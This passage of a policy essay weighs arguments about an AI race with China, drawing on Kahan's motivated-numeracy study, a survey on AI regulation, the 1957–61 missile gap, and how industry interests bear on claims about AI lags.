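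Some people fear both losing control of AI and falling behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If racing raises the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of a rival's lead by 20, it is better only if the rival's lead would be more than half as bad as losing control. That would be hard to defend if losing control meant extinction, because most people under a hostile government would still be alive.

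### How people read evidence they have a stake in

People may also choose their premises to reach a conclusion they already favour. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested how political views affect how people read a table of numbers. The researchers gave 1,111 American adults the results of a fictional experiment and asked what the results showed. Some participants read about a cream for skin rashes, and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

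The problem was difficult because the obvious comparisons gave the wrong answer. Suppose 200 people who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 people who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 71% of the users improved, compared with 83% of the others, but the cream looks effective because most of its users improved and twice as many users as non-users did.

Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. The most numerate participants did much better than the rest on the skin cream problem. When the same numbers described the handgun ban, participants' answers became less accurate and divided along political lines. The division was largest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues conclude that people good with numbers used their skill selectively, to reach the result that fitted their politics.

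If the same thing happens in AI policy, more statistical training won't get the two sides to agree. A skilled advocate can find a benchmark that puts the lag at two months or one that puts it at eight. However, the experiment tested whether people read a table correctly, and most disputes over racing continue even when both sides read the data correctly. The participants were also ordinary adults, who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. An official who does face them has more reason to get the facts right, though she may also be more committed to her party's position.

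Kahan and colleagues stress that such polarisation is rare and arises only when a factual question becomes a symbol of group loyalty. AI regulation may not have become such a symbol yet. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that political ideology did not predict whether people supported regulating AI. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about AI. These estimates combine all seven countries, so there could still be a partisan divide in the United States.

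Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The survey question was whether AI "requires regulation" in general, with no mention of a rival, so the answers don't show whether people would still want rules that might make their country lose its lead. Researchers could test this in a survey experiment by telling some respondents that China was months behind and others that it was years behind. If both groups supported regulation equally, that would mean the size of the gap doesn't shape public opinion.

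### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The United States has made policy before in response to a lag that turned out not to exist. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it launched the first two satellites soon afterwards. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. A 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970) calls this the greatest overestimate of the period.

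The agencies lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but not nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the estimate the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

| Soviet launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
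| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts could see Soviet missile tests but could not find missiles in the field, and they decided this didn't show that there were none. According to the CIA paper, they would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed some. The analysts did not know that the Soviet Union had decided to build only a few of its bulky first missiles and wait for a better design.

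Until January 1960, the estimates described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians compared them with how many the United States planned to build. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* identifies this mismatch as the main source of the false belief in a missile gap. Comparing the best model China might have next year with the model an American company has scheduled would be a similar mistake.

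When the Defense Department switched to estimating what the Soviet Union would probably build, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said there was no missile gap. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. The question was reasonable, because a new method can make a gap appear to shrink when nothing else has changed. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, replied that the agency had new evidence as well as a new method.

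John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap. In October 1960 he said of the Soviet Union that "they are going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. The intelligence agencies' forecasts supported him at the time. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful spy satellite mission, in August 1960, had reduced the uncertainty, but that definitive proof came only in late 1961.

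In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that the Air Force still believed there had been about 50 that summer. One of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a large missile force. This inference has some basis, since a well-armed country may act more boldly, but it lets a belief about the rival's intentions determine the measurement that is supposed to justify a response to those intentions.

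The correction did not reverse American policy. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines, according to *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967). McNamara called it "in a sense" irrelevant whether the Soviet Union was trying to gain the ability to disarm the United States, because the country would keep its power to retaliate either way. By the reversal test, the case for a large missile force did not depend on the gap, although the gap may have affected how quickly the country built one. Soviet forces also grew after 1961, which gave planners a new reason to keep building.

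### Where the comparison with missiles fails

Anyone with enough hardware can download and test Kimi K3, whereas American analysts in 1960 could not inspect deployed Soviet missiles. An error by a factor of 35 to 50 is therefore much less likely for released AI models. Unreleased models are more like those missiles, since outsiders have to guess both how good they are and how many copies a company is running.

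The missile problem also became solvable once satellites could photograph the launch sites and analysts could count them. In September 1961, analysts forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true number was 91. AI has no equivalent solution, because a photograph can't show how capable a model is.

The claims also differ in direction. Kennedy said that the United States was falling behind, although it never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union in those years. Supporters of racing today mostly say that its lead is too small, and most tests show that it is ahead. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", while DeepSeek and Moonshot admitted that their models trailed American ones. The missile gap is a reason to ask how analysts arrived at a number, but it doesn't show whether present estimates are too alarming or too reassuring.

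### Who gains from the story of a race

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the case for dropping safety rules survives because it serves powerful interests, offering technology companies freedom from oversight and politicians a simple story. Rendall and colleagues also note that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with special access to information and something to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats.

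The missile gap partly fits this pattern. Higher estimates of Soviet strength helped the Air Force as an institution, and the Democrats gained politically from citing them. Both groups may have believed what they said, and the Arms Control Association says it is hard to reach firm conclusions about either group's motives.

Interests explain less of the error than this account suggests, because the main problem was that nobody had good evidence. The Army and Navy favoured the low end of the joint forecast for mid-1961, but even the low figure of 140 launchers was 35 times too high. Removing the Air Force from the process would have made the error only slightly smaller.

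People who stand to gain from a claim can still be right. OpenAI would benefit from relief from state laws whether or not China was close behind, but tests by CAISI and Epoch AI suggest that China was. Supporters of other policies also have interests. Nvidia earns more if Washington loosens export controls, and Anthropic faces less competition if Washington tightens them. Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, teaches at Peking University, and an opponent could use that to dismiss his argument without answering it.

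A speaker's interests affect how much a claim is worth as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a proposed rule is equally likely to end America's lead in AI or to leave it intact, and a company says the rule would end it. If the company would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the statement should raise the listener's estimate that it is true only from 50% to 53%. An admission that the rule would leave the lead intact would be much stronger evidence. If the company would admit this 16% of the time when it was true and only 2% of the time when it was false, the listener should become 89% confident that the lead would remain intact.

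This discount applies only when the listener cannot check the company's claim. Outsiders can test a claim about Kimi K3's abilities by running the model, so the speaker's motives hardly matter. Motives matter much more for a claim about how many months of delay a safety rule would cause, because the companies hold most of the relevant information and have rarely published it.
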